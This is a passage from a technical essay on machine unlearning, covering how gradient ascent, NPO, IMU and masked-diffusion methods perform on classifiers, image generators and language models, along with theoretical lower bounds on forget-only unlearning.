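Gradient ascent damages this ten-label classifier too, and NPO, a method for language models, reduces the damage. The damage is greater when the class to be forgotten resembles classes that are kept. When one of the five CIFAR-100 classes of people, such as boys, was to be forgotten, every method reduced accuracy on that class to zero. But test accuracy fell from 77.8% to 49.5% with gradient ascent, 58.9% with NPO and 67.6% with IMU, while the retrained network scored 76.5%. Overlap between what to forget and what to keep can therefore reduce accuracy even when no text is involved.

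IMU's advantage probably comes largely from changing only the network's last layer. When it updated all the layers, accuracy on the retained pictures was 63.5%, lower than after ordinary gradient ascent. Gao and colleagues found that changing only the last layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten class to zero while leaving the features of that class intact.

On the ten-number sequences, IMU was better than NPO and SimNPO at both forgetting and retaining, this time judged by divergence from the retrained model. On TOFU, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, gradient ascent collapsed, NPO did slightly better, and IMU forgot about as well as SimNPO. Gradient ascent does badly on both labels and text because nothing limits how far it pushes the model, so that part of the difficulty doesn't depend on a large output space.

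### Large outputs without a left-to-right order

Image generators have an even larger range of outputs than language models writing short answers. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, which allows about $10^{1888}$ different images. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) trained image generators to forget whole classes, such as one digit, male faces or Labrador retrievers. Ordinary gradient ascent on the forget set could destroy the model's other abilities, even when it alternated with training on the retain set. *UNO*'s methods avoid this by keeping the training directions for the two sets as close to perpendicular as possible.

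There are many ways to draw a digit, just as there are many ways to word a fact, but the generators still stopped producing the digit they were meant to forget. A large set of unwanted outputs therefore doesn't rule out forgetting. It helps that the experimenters can count the generated images that belong to the forgotten class, and that the forget set usually contains many examples of that class. The smallest forget set, from ImageNet, had 13 pictures. Mandal and Gottwald don't attempt to remove single images because they consider the absence of one image hard to verify.

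A model can also stop generating a class but still retain some knowledge of it. Mandal and Gottwald trained their unlearned models on the forgotten images again and compared how quickly they learned with a model retrained without those images. On MNIST, the unlearned model learned the class more slowly than the retrained one, which suggests that little knowledge of it remained. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it learned the class faster, so some knowledge had probably survived. Results can differ this much between datasets even when the kind of output is the same.

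Masked-diffusion language models allow a closer comparison with ordinary left-to-right ones. They start from an answer that is all blanks and fill in tokens over several rounds, in no fixed order, using the words on both sides. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) tested two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on TOFU. The facts and possible wordings are much the same as for a left-to-right model, and the model size is also similar in many experiments.

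LLaDA still leaked facts after an earlier method, masked diffusion unlearning (MDU), was applied. It answered a question about an author's birthplace with a garbled sentence that contained the correct answer, "Seoul". With another setting, it replied fluently that she was born "in the vibrant city of Seoul", which wasn't the wording of the reference answer. So even a model that doesn't write from left to right can use new words to reveal a fact it was meant to forget.

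Without a fixed order, a model can also recover a fact from more contexts. A left-to-right model learns a twenty-token answer from only twenty contexts, but a masked model can see any combination of the other tokens, and there are over a million ways to mask parts of the answer. MDU trains the model towards what the original model predicts when the question is masked. But parts of the answer stay visible when MDU computes this target, and seeing "Yun-Hwa" makes the missing "Hsiao" easy to guess. Garber and Tirer therefore mask the whole answer when they compute the target.

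They also reverse the direction of the KL divergence in MDU's loss. Let $q_k$ be the model's probability for token $k$ and $p_k$ the target's. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the token's logit are

$$\text{MDU:}\quad q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right), \qquad \text{reversed:}\quad q_k - p_k.$$

Suppose the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.999, the target gives it 0.1, and we treat all the other tokens as one option. The derivative for "Seoul" is about 0.009 with MDU's loss and 0.899 with the reversed loss, so MDU hardly changes the probabilities of the tokens the model is most confident in. The formulas apply to any softmax, including a classifier's, and the problem depends on the model's confidence rather than the number of options.

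With both changes, the method made the model forget at least as much as MDU and adapted left-to-right methods did, while preserving more of its other knowledge. The model usually gave an empty answer to questions about the forgotten material. Empty answers avoid leaks, but they show that some methods can suppress many wordings at once by teaching the model to write nothing.

### A limit that already applies to two labels

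Theory is another way to test whether the number of outputs matters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. These include gradient ascent and NPO, unless they also train on the retain set.

A classifier with two labels could find the leftmost positive example on a line and label everything from there onwards positive. It would learn a threshold of 3 from a dataset with positive examples at 3 and 5, and the same threshold from one with positive examples at 3 and 90. If someone asks to delete the example at 3, retraining without it gives thresholds of 5 and 90 respectively. But an unlearning method that receives only the original threshold and the forget set has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't determine which new threshold is correct.

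The theorem generalises this example. Suppose $N$ datasets of equal size contain the same forget set and lead to the same distribution of trained models. After the deletion, their retrained models fall into separate regions at least $\Delta$ apart, each with probability at least $1-\kappa$. The unlearning method has to satisfy two conditions:

- For every dataset and every permitted request, its output must be within $\varepsilon$ of what it produces when given the retrained model and nothing to delete. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, taken in both directions.
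- When there is nothing to delete, it must return a model within distance $r$ of the one it received, except with probability at most $\Gamma(r)$.

Write $\gamma = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and $u = \kappa + \Gamma(r)$. For every $r$ below $\Delta/2$ with $0 < u < 1$,

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u),\;\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N} - \log u\right\}.$$

This is because a single distribution of unlearned models would have to be close to $N$ distributions concentrated in different places. With $N=2$ and $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.2 if $u=0.01$, and at least 12.4 if $u$ is one in a million.

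The number of labels or tokens does not appear in this bound. $N$ is the number of datasets, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between models. Support vector machines, another kind of two-label classifier, are an even harder case. Their retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for all datasets.

A second theorem gives the amount of information $I(M;S)$ that the trained model $M$ must contain about its dataset $S$. It assumes a finite set $\mathcal{W}$ of possible models. If $W_i$ is the retrained model after request $U_i$, then for any ordering of $K$ requests

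$$I(M;S) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[H(W_i \mid W_{<i}, U_{\le i}) - h(\tilde\beta) - \tilde\beta\log(|\mathcal{W}|-1)\Big].$$

The first term is the new information in each retrained model. The other two allow for errors. Here $\tilde\beta$ limits the chance that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one, and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Suppose a threshold classifier learns from 1,000 points among 1,024,000 possible positions. In the paper's construction, its threshold contains 10 bits of information about the data. The model would need at least 1,000 bits to handle every request to delete up to 100 points without error.

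This bound does depend on the size of the model space, $|\mathcal{W}|$. A larger output space may require a larger model, so outputs could matter indirectly, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem also requires a guarantee for every possible dataset, and it compares models instead of their answers. A particular language model may have memorised enough to avoid the problem, or may give the right answers with different parameters. Radić and colleagues leave open whether methods could use what large models memorise in this way.

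Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, obtain a different bound for generative models. It applies to a standard approach, which reweights the original model's outputs with a classifier that separates retain examples from forget examples. If $p_f$ is the distribution of the forget data and $\delta$ measures the classifier's excess error, the error on forgotten content is at most of order

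$$\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty \sqrt{\delta},$$

where $\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty$ is the highest point of the distribution. They also construct a case with an error of order $\lVert p_f \rVert_\infty\,\delta$, so the dependence on the peak is unavoidable for this approach. Sharply concentrated content is therefore hard to remove in this way, however many outputs are possible. Their own method flattens the original distribution before reweighting it. This makes the error bound less sensitive to the peak, but the flattening introduces an error of its own. The theorems assume continuous outputs, whose density can be arbitrarily high. A text's probability can't exceed 1, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language models.

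Block and colleagues do think the large output space makes unlearning harder to evaluate, because the exact distance between an unlearned language model and the ideal one is an average over too many texts to compute.

### What was measured and what is inferred

Several results here are direct measurements. A 7-billion-parameter model scored near chance when it could choose only among four letters. NPO treated short and long sequences unequally with a vocabulary of ten. Masked-diffusion models leaked facts although they don't generate text in left-to-right order. Li and colleagues also measured probability moving to paraphrases in an ordinary language model.

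The claim that the many wordings of a fact account for most of the remaining difficulty is an inference. The measurements fit it, but none of these experiments varied the number of wordings while keeping the model, the facts and the unlearning method the same. A direct test could train two copies of one model on the same invented facts, one to answer always with a fixed code and the other with freely worded sentences. After identical unlearning, researchers would compare how much more each copy reveals than its own retrained version. Repeating the test with facts that overlap with the retain set to different degrees would separate the effect of wording from that of shared knowledge. Until someone runs such an experiment, the share of the difficulty due to the outputs is unknown.
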